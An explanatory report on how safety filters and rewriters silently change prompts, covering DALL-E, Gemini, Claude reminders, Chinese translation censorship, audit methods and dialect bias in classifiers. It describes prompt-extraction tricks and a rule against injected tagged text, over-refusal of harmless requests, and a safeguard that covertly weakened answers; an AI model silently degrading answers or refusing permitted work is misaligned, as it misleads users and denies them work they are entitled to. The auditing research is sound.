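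A judge that grades the answer against the edited prompt measures the model's competence but misses the distortion the edit introduced. Suppose a user asks for a short history of gay bars in Chicago, and a sanitizer changes the prompt to "Write a short history of bars in Chicago". An essay on Prohibition and neighborhood taverns could deserve full marks as an answer to the edited prompt and low marks as an answer to the original. A user who never saw the edited prompt can't tell that the edit caused the poor fit.

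*IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into the training of a guard model that rewrites prompts. For prompts labeled harmless or mostly harmless, the reward depends on how well the response y′ answers the original prompt x. For prompts that may be harmful, the reward is the average of the response's scores against x and the rewritten prompt x′, so the rewriter has some freedom to depart from the original request.

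Answers also vary by chance. A model can recommend a clinic visit on one run and home treatment on the next, with no change to the prompt. A fair test therefore has to run the original prompt more than once and subtract this natural variation:

effect of the edit = share of answers that change after the edit − share that change when the same prompt runs again

Without the second term, an edit gets the blame for ordinary randomness.

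### Hidden rewriting in an image generator

In December 2023, Jahani, Manning and colleagues tested silent edits on people who didn't know software might rewrite their prompts (*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 2024). The edits were meant to improve image quality, not to enforce a safety rule. At the time, OpenAI's interface for the image generator DALL-E 3 sent each prompt by default to the language model GPT-4, which typically added detail or restructured the wording before passing it to DALL-E 3.

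The researchers gave each participant one of 15 target images and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least 10 prompts. The best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of a $4 payment. The final sample included 1,893 people, randomly assigned to the older DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its default prompt rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone. That instruction greatly reduced the rewriting but didn't eliminate it.

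This design avoids much of the difficulty of judging intent from words, because everyone's goal was a picture the researchers already had. They generated 10 images from each prompt and measured the average cosine similarity between those images and the target.

| Version | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, rewriting mostly suppressed | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3, silent rewriting | 0.0069 |

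Silent rewriting erased 58 percent of the newer model's benefit, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 40 to 76 percent. The full benefit was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations. A second image-similarity measure, designed to match human perception more closely, gave consistent results.

Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4 had often added extraneous details to the prompts it rewrote or subtly changed their meaning. Rewriting may also have made it harder for people to learn from mistakes. Roughly half of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to the version of DALL-E 3 that left prompts mostly unedited came from people adapting their prompts to the new model. To adapt, people need to see how a change in wording changes the picture, and hidden rewriting makes that harder to see.

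The task favored following prompts literally, but someone who types "a nice birthday card" has no exact picture in mind and may welcome the additions. The result is also three years old and covers only one pairing of models, so it can't be used as a figure for current systems.

More recent work suggests that the outcome depends on what developers train the rewriter to do. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) describes a rewriter trained with feedback on 24 aspects of how well an image matches the text, and reports that it significantly improved the match between the image and the user's original prompt. This training rewarded fidelity, whereas the DALL-E 3 experiment used GPT-4 for more general improvements.

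Developers still report that rewriting can change what the user asked for. According to *Maestro* (2025), a rewriting model given a fantastical prompt may treat the scene as illogical and "fix" it into something the user didn't want. The Maestro system therefore checks each new prompt against the original and corrects anything that violates the original's core concepts. In *Seeing is Believing* (2026), Liu, Ji and colleagues blame rewriters that infer too much from a brief prompt. Their system first generates a draft image to guide what is added to the prompt.

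*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) likewise criticizes rewriters that pad prompts with invented details, and argues for rewriting only when the user's intent is unclear. Its developers say that rewriting this way "can only help and never hurt". The goal is sound, but it depends on the rewriter being able to tell when a prompt is unclear. A model may mistake an unusual prompt, like the fantastical ones in Maestro, for an unclear one even when the author's meaning is plain.

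Outsiders can repeat the comparison on some current products. *Pixel is All You Need* (November 2026) used a setting in Alibaba's developer interface that turns an image model's own prompt rewriting on or off. GPT-Image-2.5 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image always run their language model, so the researchers could report results for them only with rewriting enabled. Outsiders therefore can't get the unedited baseline for those two models that made the DALL-E 3 experiment possible.

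### Small edits to medical messages

An edit can also change the answer even when it leaves the question intact. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that should have made no medical difference. They swapped or removed gender markers, made the tone uncertain or colorful, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, and converted text to all lowercase or all capitals. To keep gender clinically irrelevant, they excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

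The researchers sent the messages to four models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med. The main test used cancer patients' questions and health questions from the online forum Reddit. They recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinician, or to get a resource such as a lab test. They ran each message three times and subtracted the variation between repeated runs of the unaltered message.

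| Edit | Extra changes in advice about managing at home | Extra changes in advice about visiting a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Gender markers removed | 7.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Colorful language added | 12.9 points | 5.4 points |
| Extra spaces added | 6.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Text converted to lowercase | 6.0 points | 1.3 points |

These figures come from edits made by researchers, not by a safety filter. Of these edits, removing gender markers is the most similar to a filter deleting an identity term. The lowercase result also matters, because a developer might add lowercasing to a cleaning routine without expecting it to affect the answer.

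The edits often led the models to recommend less care. When the researchers removed gender markers, the models wrongly switched to recommending home management about 3 points more often than on repeated runs of the original prompt. Adding colorful language raised the rate by about 6 points. After most of the edits, the models also wrongly advised female patients against seeing a clinician more often than they did male patients. Overall accuracy in this part of the study didn't change, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed the problem.

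A second test, on diagnosis, used 1,333 cases presented as written summaries or simulated conversations. Here, removing gender markers did lower accuracy, by 7 to 9 points depending on the format.

Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages for gender and tone and extracted the recommendations from the answers, though the researchers checked samples of both by hand. If it accidentally dropped a symptom while rewriting, the tested models would look more sensitive to the edits than they are. That can't explain the results for spaces and capitalization, because simple text-matching rules made those edits. The tested models are now several generations old, and newer ones may be less sensitive.

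A follow-up study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared how 36 medical students and the same kinds of models responded to original and altered cases. The students' decisions were more stable than the models' when gender or style changed. This suggests that those edits mostly preserved the medical question and that the models were reacting to details they should have ignored.

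The pattern reversed when GPT-4 turned a case into a simulated conversation or a summary of that conversation. The students then recommended more self-management and fewer tests, while the models changed less. The researchers warn that these formats may hide or play down clinical information. A safety system that rewrites a whole prompt carries a similar risk, since a model's answer can stay the same even when the rewrite has dropped something the patient said.

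### Deleting private details

The best recent evidence on how much deletions harm answers comes from research on redaction. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements. They removed one statement at a time, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the original and edited prompts, and had a separate model score the quality of the answers. A negative number means the deletion made the answer worse.

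| Detail removed | User's purpose | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Social and family information | Carrying out a task | −14.25 |
| Health information | Personal conversation or support | −5.78 |
| Social and family information | Personal conversation or support | −2.07 |
| Health information | Analysis and reasoning | +0.12 |
| Health information | Carrying out a task | +0.19 |
| Financial information | Looking up information | +0.56 |

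A personal detail can be essential to one request and irrelevant to another. Someone who wants help planning a family dinner has to mention the family, but their bank balance doesn't matter to a question about the capital of Peru. Liu, Xie and colleagues attribute the small gains to the removal of distracting details. The largest gain is about 4 percent of the size of the largest loss, so it is safer to conclude that these deletions did no harm.

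Replacing a detail with an invented one was sometimes much worse than deleting it. When users asked the model to carry out a task, deleting health information scored about 14 points higher than replacing it. The model treated the invented condition as fact and solved the wrong problem. Replacement did slightly better in personal conversations, where a made-up illness kept the tone sympathetic, and in financial problems, where a dummy figure let the model demonstrate the calculation.

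Two deletions together can also do more damage than their separate effects would suggest. For statements A and B, with ΔR as the change in quality, the researchers calculated

I = ΔR(A, B) − (ΔR(A) + ΔR(B))

The result was −6.05 for health information combined with interests and beliefs. If a user mentions a heart condition and a new interest in cycling, either statement hints at why they are asking, but removing both leaves the model without that context. A filter that tests one word at a time would underestimate the effect of removing both.

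*LLM-Redactor* (2026) reports a simpler comparison, in which a small model answered each prompt with and without its personal data and a judge picked the better answer. The judge preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt in 78 percent of 50 cases, and a judge from a different model family did so in 75 percent of 20 cases. For prompts containing secrets such as access keys, the original judge preferred the unredacted version in 80 percent of 50 cases. The paper calls this effect modest, but a preference count can't establish that because it shows how often the redacted version lost, not by how much. An answer that omits the user's name and one that omits the user's allergy each count as one loss.

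These results conflict with *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), which describes word-level sanitization as efficient "without degrading performance". The paper's main criticism is that the method protects users less than they think, because the surrounding context can still reveal the deleted information. If the results and this criticism are both right, a user can lose part of the answer while most of their private information stays exposed.

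Careful replacement can preserve much more. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) tested language models that swap private details for realistic substitutes. The sentiment of the text stayed the same in every case, its topic barely changed, and answers to factual questions about it were between 93 and 95 percent accurate. Answer accuracy is the most informative of the three measures, since a text can keep its topic while its meaning reverses.

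Editing also works better when it takes the user's purpose into account. Liu, Xie and colleagues trained a small model to decide whether to keep, remove or replace each sensitive statement. In the mode that favors usefulness, a judge rated 86.8 percent of the final answers at least as good as the answers to the original prompts, partly because the model kept about 63 percent of the sensitive statements.

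Their system also puts withheld details back into the answer before the user reads it. In a test with an untrained version of the small model, this step raised the share of answers judged at least as good from 62 to 65.5 percent. The gain is small because this step can easily restore a name to a letter, but it can't fix advice written without knowledge of an illness by adding the illness afterward.

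### The rate nobody has measured

The most favorable evidence on safety editing comes from IntentionReasoner, a system that sorts prompts into four levels, from completely harmless to completely harmful. It refuses only the completely harmful prompts and can rewrite the rest. Its two larger versions refused almost none of the harmless prompts across six test sets, while several established guard models wrongly flagged around 20 percent.

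Shen and colleagues counted an error on a harmless prompt only if the system refused it outright, so rewriting a harmless question into a different one still counted as a success. The near-zero error rate therefore means that users with harmless prompts would almost always get an answer, but not necessarily to the question they asked.

The researchers also tested how rewriting affects ordinary prompts. With the largest version of their rewriter, the answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, won 41.3 percent of comparisons on a standard benchmark, up from 36.1 percent without rewriting. But judges tend to favor longer answers, and after a correction for length, the score fell slightly, from 36.9 to 36.5 percent. For a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, scores rose only a little or fell slightly, and the researchers recommend that operators of large models rewrite only borderline prompts. On average,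 rewriting did little harm to ordinary requests. But an average can hide a few prompts that changed completely, and the prompts that safety filters tend to flag by mistake are not ordinary ones.

None of these experiments measures how often a safety filter's edit changes the answer to a harmless prompt. HyPS's editing tests used harmful prompts. The DALL-E 3 experiment tested rewriting for quality, the medical studies tested researchers' own alterations, and the redaction studies tested the removal of private data. To measure this, an experiment would collect harmless prompts that a filter had flagged, let the system edit them, and grade each answer against the original request. Repeated runs of the unedited prompt would serve as the baseline.

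With that rate, we could estimate how many users a filter's false positives affect. Suppose that, in the invented service with 38 wrongly flagged prompts a day, answers missed the original request 30 percent of the time when the prompts were edited and 5 percent of the time when they weren't. The edits would then account for the 25-point difference, or about 10 people a day who got an answer to something they hadn't asked.

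## Which products have changed prompts without telling users, and how did it come to light?

Outsiders have confirmed hidden prompt changes in only a few products, and most of those changes added words instead of deleting flagged ones. OpenAI and, according to several reports, Google added words about race and gender to image requests. Anthropic attaches reminders to some messages people send to its chatbot, Claude. The clearest deletions come from translation services in China, which drop politically sensitive text. No confirmed case involves a general chatbot cutting a flagged word from a question and answering what was left, so the gay bars example remains hypothetical.

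A company can also leave the prompt unchanged but send it to a different model. The answer may then be worse, and the user may not know why.

### Race and gender words in DALL-E 2

In July 2022, OpenAI announced "a new technique" to make its image generator, DALL-E 2, show people who better reflected the world's diversity. It said the technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving a race or gender. In the company's own tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement didn't mention changing prompts, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI had improved the model.

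*A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts how a Twitter user, Andy Baio, worked out the method the same day. He gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and it returned pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the end of some prompts. His prompt exposed them because a word added after "a sign that spells" becomes the text on the sign, whereas a word added after "firefighter" changes the person in the picture.

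Others got similar results, including Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, whose prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced an image of a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt, which made coincidence unlikely. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the system modified "underspecified" prompts about people, adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". The company declined to give New Scientist access to run its own tests.

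OpenAI had therefore disclosed the purpose of the change and when it applied, but not that it was editing what people typed. It again called the change a "technique" when it opened DALL-E 2 to more users, this time with "CEO" as the example. Someone who asked for a firefighter with no particular person in mind probably lost nothing. But the edit also made the model look less biased than it was. Offert and Phan wrote that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that the lack of transparency made it hard for the public to judge how much bias a model had inherited.

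### Names removed by DALL-E 3

OpenAI was more open about the next version. When it added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, it published an explanation of how ChatGPT would rewrite requests before passing them to the image generator. Some rewrites were meant to improve the pictures, and others enforced rules. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and added details about people's race or gender.

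In OpenAI's examples, "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii", and LeBron James became "A professional basketball player". These edits replace only the named person, so the user still gets a competent picture of the requested scene, but with the wrong person in it.

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt could change its meaning and might not match what the user wanted. Early versions added too much to prompts. One rewritten prompt for a scene about tiny potato kings included a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens.

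The company also tested 500 prompts from early users that it considered likely to produce a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of them, and the image component, which includes a filter on finished pictures, refused another 29 percent. About 0.7 percent produced a public figure anyway, and the remaining 36.5 percent or so produced an image of something else. That remainder doesn't measure how often ChatGPT edited prompts, because it may combine prompts from which ChatGPT had removed a name with prompts that never asked for a celebrity. The results do show that the same product can openly refuse some requests for a famous person and substitute something else for others.

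Whether people saw the new wording depended on how they accessed DALL-E 3. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the developer forum post *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, explained that the system rewrote prompts "for safety reasons, and to add more detail". Developers who connected their own software to the model received the edited text in a field called "revised_prompt", which they could show to users or ignore. The participants in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, for instance, didn't know that their prompts might change.

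Developers couldn't turn the rewriting off. In another thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one developer complained that a request for OpenAI's logo on a green background had become a request for an emblem of "openness and artificial intelligence". The result was a green coin with a dollar sign. Developers could control the rewriting only through instructions in the prompt itself. An OpenAI employee suggested starting with "I NEED to test how the tool works with extremely simple prompts", followed by an instruction not to add detail.

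Microsoft, which sold access to the same model, didn't let its customers disable or customize the feature either. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the goal as more diverse, higher-quality images "while maintaining intent", and lists public figures and trademarked characters among the things the rewriting was meant to exclude. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026.

Outsiders found more rules by asking DALL-E 3 for its instructions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Different accounts received the same text, which suggests that the model was copying real instructions and not inventing them. One rule allowed the system to replace the name of an artist from the past 100 years with adjectives describing the artist's style.

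### Gemini's historical pictures

Google launched image generation in its Gemini chatbot in February 2024 and paused pictures of people about three weeks later. Users had asked for historical scenes and received inaccurate images, including racially diverse Nazis. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan apologized and promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

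Raghavan didn't mention prompt rewriting; that part of the story comes from outside Google. About two weeks before the pause, AI specialist Peter Gostev shared a way to make Gemini reveal its instructions for generating images. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that he observed Google explicitly adding mentions of different ethnicities when it modified a user's prompt. *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, also attributes the failure to prompt rewriting and notes that DALL-E 3 had made similar edits.

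The evidence for hidden edits is weaker here than for DALL-E 2, because "tuning" could refer to added words, to the model's training or to both. But the errors are what one would expect from added words. A program that only checks whether the user named a race would add ethnicities to both "a firefighter" and "a German soldier in 1939". The first prompt leaves ethnicity open, but the date and country in the second already imply what most of the soldiers looked like, so the added words contradict the request.

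*Use prompt rewriter*, a page in Google's current developer manual, openly describes a rewriter for Imagen, the family of models behind the Gemini feature. The rewriter is on by default, but developers can switch it off. In Google's web console, users see the rewritten prompt and can edit it before generating an image. Software that calls Imagen directly gets the rewritten prompt back only if the original was shorter than 30 words. Developers who send longer prompts can't see what changed, even though long prompts usually contain more details that a rewrite could alter.

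### Reminders attached to messages to Claude

A company can change what a model reads without editing the user's message by adding text of its own. Anthropic does this with Claude and has disclosed it in its published system prompts, the standing instructions Claude receives at the start of a conversation. In the April 2026 prompt in *System Prompts*, Anthropic tells Claude that it may receive reminders or warnings, sometimes because "the person's message has triggered a classifier". The prompt lists six, including an "ethics_reminder" and a "cyber_warning". Anthropic's September 2026 system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 repeats the list.

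In these prompts, Anthropic gives a location for only one of them, the "long_conversation_reminder". It adds this reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions as a conversation grows. Anthropic doesn't specify there where the classifier-triggered warnings go.

Anthropic points out that when its own text and the user's are mixed, a user can type something that claims to come from Anthropic. It therefore instructs Claude to be cautious about tagged text in the user's message if that text encourages Claude to act against its values. The model has to judge who wrote each part, which is the same weakness that makes prompt injection possible.

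These publications disclose that reminders exist but not their wording, and readers can't tell whether a reminder was sent with their own message. Anthropic also acknowledges that it publishes only one version of its main prompt, used in some chats with web search off, and that other chats use versions it keeps private. The programmer Simon Willison noticed this gap when Claude Fable 5.1 described detailed rules for ending an abusive conversation that weren't in the published prompt. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) concluded that crucial portions remained unpublished. His evidence was partly the model's description of its own instructions, which models can invent, but Anthropic itself acknowledges that unpublished versions exist.

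### Weakened answers and visible model switches

The most recent dispute, in June 2026, concerned the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had a safeguard restricting help with developing advanced language models. On cybersecurity and biology, the product openly redirected users to a less powerful model. On language model development, Claude still answered, but with what Anthropic called "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness", and the company described the safeguard as "not visible to the user", according to Fortune (2026). A researcher could therefore receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it.

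This restriction leaves the user in the same position as a silent edit does, though it is not a confirmed case of prompt editing. It came to light because Anthropic described it in the model's system card, a public report on the model's abilities and risks. Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them it won't. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

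The company reversed course almost immediately. WinBuzzer (2026) quotes its apology, "We made the wrong trade-off", and its promise that flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic later made the same commitment for a new cybersecurity classifier. It acknowledged that its safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous, so some people with harmless requests will get these notices.

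By September, Fable 5 and 5.1 were running automated checks on every request. Anthropic warns users to expect frequent switches to another model during cybersecurity work, and advises against using these two models for professional biology research. For Opus 5, users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation without changing the message, and the user can edit it and try again or send it as is to a less capable model.

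### Sentences missing from translations

The clearest evidence of deletion comes from machine translation. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied five services available in China in 2024, according to OTTIAQ, Quebec's professional order of translators. The services were Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft's Bing. Together they had 11,634 distinct censorship rules, according to Lantern, an online collection of findings from censorship research. All five omitted content automatically, and only Alibaba displayed a notice, "Query csi check not pass", which would tell a user little about what was missing.

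Alibaba's and Bing's translation services scan only the text the user submits, as a prompt filter would. Baidu and Tencent apply the same rules to the submitted text and the translation, while Youdao uses different rules for each. If a sentence is missing from a Baidu translation, the user can't tell from that alone which check removed it.

Tencent usually drops the offending sentence, but some terms make it withhold the entire translation. Lantern lists 15 ways of writing Xi Jinping's name that have this effect, including nicknames and his name spelled backward. A withheld translation is easier to notice, because a blank page is obviously a failure. A translation missing one sentence still looks complete, and people who need a translator usually can't check it against the original.

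Omissions are also easier to detect in the translations Citizen Lab studied than in chatbot answers. A translation should contain everything in the source, so an auditor who reads both languages can point to the missing sentence. When a chatbot's answer leaves something out, it might simply be short, because a question has many acceptable answers.

### How an outside audit works

An auditor can test a chatbot for hidden edits by sending pairs of prompts that differ in one word and comparing the answers. In an invented example, an auditor sends "Write a short history of gay bars in Chicago" and "Write a short history of jazz bars in Chicago" 100 times each. Of the answers, 40 in the first set never mention gay people and 5 in the second never mention jazz. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 46, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

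The repeated runs average out chance variation in the answers and help catch filters that work inconsistently. On Tencent's service, 4 to 5 percent of the rules the researchers found worked only some of the time. The researchers suspected that different servers were running different lists, or that the company was changing its rules quickly. A single pair of prompts could miss such a rule or make it seem to apply every time.

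Even a large and reliable difference doesn't prove that anyone edited the prompt. The auditor observes

y = M(E(x))

where x is the prompt, E is whatever the software does to it, M is the model and y is the answer. If E deletes "gay" and M answers faithfully, the result is an essay on taverns. If E does nothing and M has learned to avoid the subject, or knows less about gay bars than about jazz bars, the result can be the same essay. The test measures the combined effect of E and M, and no number of additional pairs of this kind will separate them.

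The auditor needs a way to hold either the model or the editing constant. The best is a switch that turns the editing off, like the one Google provides for Imagen, because the auditor can then send the same prompt to the same model with and without the edit. If the product returns the edited prompt, as DALL-E 3 does, the auditor doesn't need this comparison. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run it without the company's filters, provided the company uses the same version.

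Without any of these, an auditor can look for a prompt that reveals the edit, as Baio did when he found a sentence that the image generator would complete with whatever OpenAI had added. To detect deletions, an auditor might ask a chatbot to count the words in a quoted sentence or to repeat it exactly. A count that is consistently one too low for sentences containing "gay", but correct for matched sentences, would point to a deletion. But models miscount, they may decline to repeat an offensive word, and a filter on the answer could remove the word.

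Disguising a word's spelling can provide another clue. A word list that contains "gay" may miss "g-a-y", which a capable model will usually understand. If the disguised version gets a better answer, a text filter is the more likely cause. This test works less well against a classifier that has learned such spellings, and the odd spelling may itself affect the model's answer.

Rare edits are even harder to catch. If a safeguard affects 0.03 percent of traffic, as Anthropic estimated for its hidden restriction, an auditor sending randomly chosen prompts would need about 10,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of triggering it once, and would then have to recognize that answer as unusual. Auditors therefore have to guess which subjects will trigger a filter, and they will miss any they don't think of.

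### Refusals that audits throw away

Audits can miss unequal treatment even when it is visible in a model's responses. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined the common practice in bias studies of discarding refusals before scoring the remaining answers. If a model refuses one group more often than another, this practice removes evidence of the unequal treatment, even though a reply such as "I can't assist with that request" contains little to score.

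The researchers wrote prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set, they asked the model how it would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person or working with them. In the other, they asked what action to take in areas such as housing assistance and caregiving. They collected 120 responses per set from each of three small open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The experiments measured refusals and biased answers and didn't involve any prompt editing.

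All of the confirmed refusals came from Llama. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 1.76. A standard audit would have removed these 154 responses before scoring.

Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored everything with seven tools: two word lists, one toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. The table shows results for the first set of prompts. A ratio above 1 means a tool measured more bias in responses about North Koreans than in responses about Americans.

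| Scoring tool | Ratio without refusals | Ratio with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 |

Three of the four ratios fell, so including the refusals made the model look fairer to the group it refused more often. Polite refusals contain no insults, and these tools mostly scored them as clean. HurtLex appeared to detect the problem only because its list of hurtful words includes "can", which the software had split off from "can't". Without that entry, the ratio with refusals was 0.77. The toxicity classifier flagged none of the refusals, and the two Gemma judges flagged most responses of every kind.

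Each tool scores one response at a time, so even a better judge wouldn't detect a disparity that exists only between groups of responses. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias scores. Refusals can also be miscounted. A search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed twenty of Llama's refusals to North Korean prompts in the second set because they contained a curly one. That error alone would have reduced the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15.

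The results come from one small model, and the researchers caution that Llama may have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself. The results show that an audit can miss a large disparity because of a step that few people check, but they don't show how common the pattern is in current products.

Silent edits would be even harder for an auditor to count. If software had deleted "North Korean" from the same prompts, Llama would probably have answered more of them, leaving fewer "I can't" responses for a search to find. The answers would have described a person of no stated nationality and might well have scored as less biased. The audit would then have recorded equal treatment of a group whose name the model never received. To count these cases by group, an auditor would need both the original and edited prompts, which usually only the operator has.

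## Are speakers of some dialects flagged more often?

Some filters flag harmless text in African American English (AAE) at least twice as often as harmless text in Standard American English (SAE), while others flag almost no harmless text in either variety. Most of the evidence concerns flags. Outsiders can run many of the filters that trigger edits and count the flags, but they rarely see the edited prompts. Only one experiment tests what happens to harmless dialect prompts when a safety system alters them.

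African American English (AAE) has its own grammatical rules, which let a speaker leave out "is" or use two negatives for one. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives the examples "She at the library studying" and "I ain't bothering nobody". Many Black Americans don't speak AAE, and some of its speakers aren't Black, so a test of dialect measures the treatment of a racial group only indirectly.

### Tweets and the people who labeled them

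In 2019, two research teams found that classifiers trained on popular collections of tweets flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) more often. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections labeled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and another of about 100,000. They identified AAE with a statistical model that used census data to learn which words are typical of tweets from Black neighborhoods. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely workers were to have labeled it "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.36).

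The team then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that workers had not labeled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3 percent of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in wording typical of white users. The second classifier's corresponding error rates for the "abusive" label were 26.0 and 4.5 percent.

The problem did not show up in overall accuracy. The first classifier was right about 94.3 percent of AAE tweets but only 87.5 percent of the white-aligned ones. Its accuracy and false positive rate for AAE together imply that workers had labeled at least 87 percent of the AAE test tweets offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly every AAE tweet would have agreed with them most of the time.

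Sap and colleagues suspected that workers were misreading the dialect, so they ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and new workers. Without any information about the author, workers said 42.5 percent of the time that an AAE tweet could offend someone. That fell to 33.1 percent when the researchers identified the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The experiment shows that a little context changes the labels, and the workers who labeled the original collections had none. It doesn't establish which labels were right because, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

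A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, including the mistaken ones. The 46.3 percent figure may be too low, because it counts only tweets that the workers hadn't labeled offensive. If a worker and the classifier both misread a harmless tweet as offensive, the test counts the classifier's answer as correct.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and ran them on new tweets. The largest gaps came from the classifier trained on a collection that Davidson had helped create. It labeled as offensive 17.3 percent of tweets by users with mostly Black-aligned wording, against 6.5 percent for users with white-aligned wording. For hate speech, the figures were 4.9 and 1.9 percent. Nobody had checked which of the new tweets were abusive, so these are rates of flagging,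 not false positive rates.

Part of the gap could come from one group using more of the words that classifiers treat as abusive. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared tweets that contained the same word. One of the words they tested was a form of the n-word that many Black Americans use without hostility. Among tweets with that word, the same classifier labeled 57.8 percent of the Black-aligned ones and 64.5 percent of the white-aligned ones hate speech, which reverses the earlier gap. It labeled nearly all the others offensive, so a system that edited anything with either label would have edited almost the same share of each group's tweets containing that word.

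However, that word and the sexist insult they also tested explain little of the original gap. The share of tweets containing either word differed between the groups by about 3 percentage points, while the share labeled offensive or hateful differed by almost 14. The rest must come from other words or from the dialect itself, and the study doesn't separate the two.

Collecting tweets by keyword made the problem worse. Davidson's earlier team had searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech. Some of those terms are common in everyday AAE, so the search returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets, and workers then labeled many of them offensive.

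Ghimire found a similar gap in toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier trained on online comments. The classifier gave 10,000 AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.279 and 10,000 SAE tweets an average of 0.148, a ratio Ghimire reports as 1.8. For the category "identity hate", the ratio was almost 9, though both averages were below 0.05.

The typical AAE tweet still scored only about 0.05, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have passed most AAE tweets. But a filter set at any threshold between the extremes would have flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets, so raising the threshold would not have removed the gap.

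Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and relied on a model to identify the dialect. The tweets compared were also on different subjects, so some of the difference may reflect what people were tweeting about.

### One request in six varieties of English

A better test keeps the request the same and changes only the dialect. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) did this with filters for image generators. It started with 4,616 SAE prompts, of which 2,400 were harmless descriptions based on everyday photo captions and 2,216 were harmful. The language model GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in AAE (which the paper calls AAVE), Chicano English, Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts.

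The table shows the false positive rates of three filters: NSFW-T, an open-source toxicity classifier from 2022; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt's embedding with those of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.58% | 3.79% | 0.21% |
| AAE | 32.37% | 8.08% | 0.09% |
| Chicano English | 43.75% | 2.83% | 0.21% |
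| Singaporean English | 21.29% | 8.62% | 0.25% |
| Indian English | 15.70% | 1.29% | 0.17% |
| Jamaican English | 8.04% | 6.46% | 0.17% |

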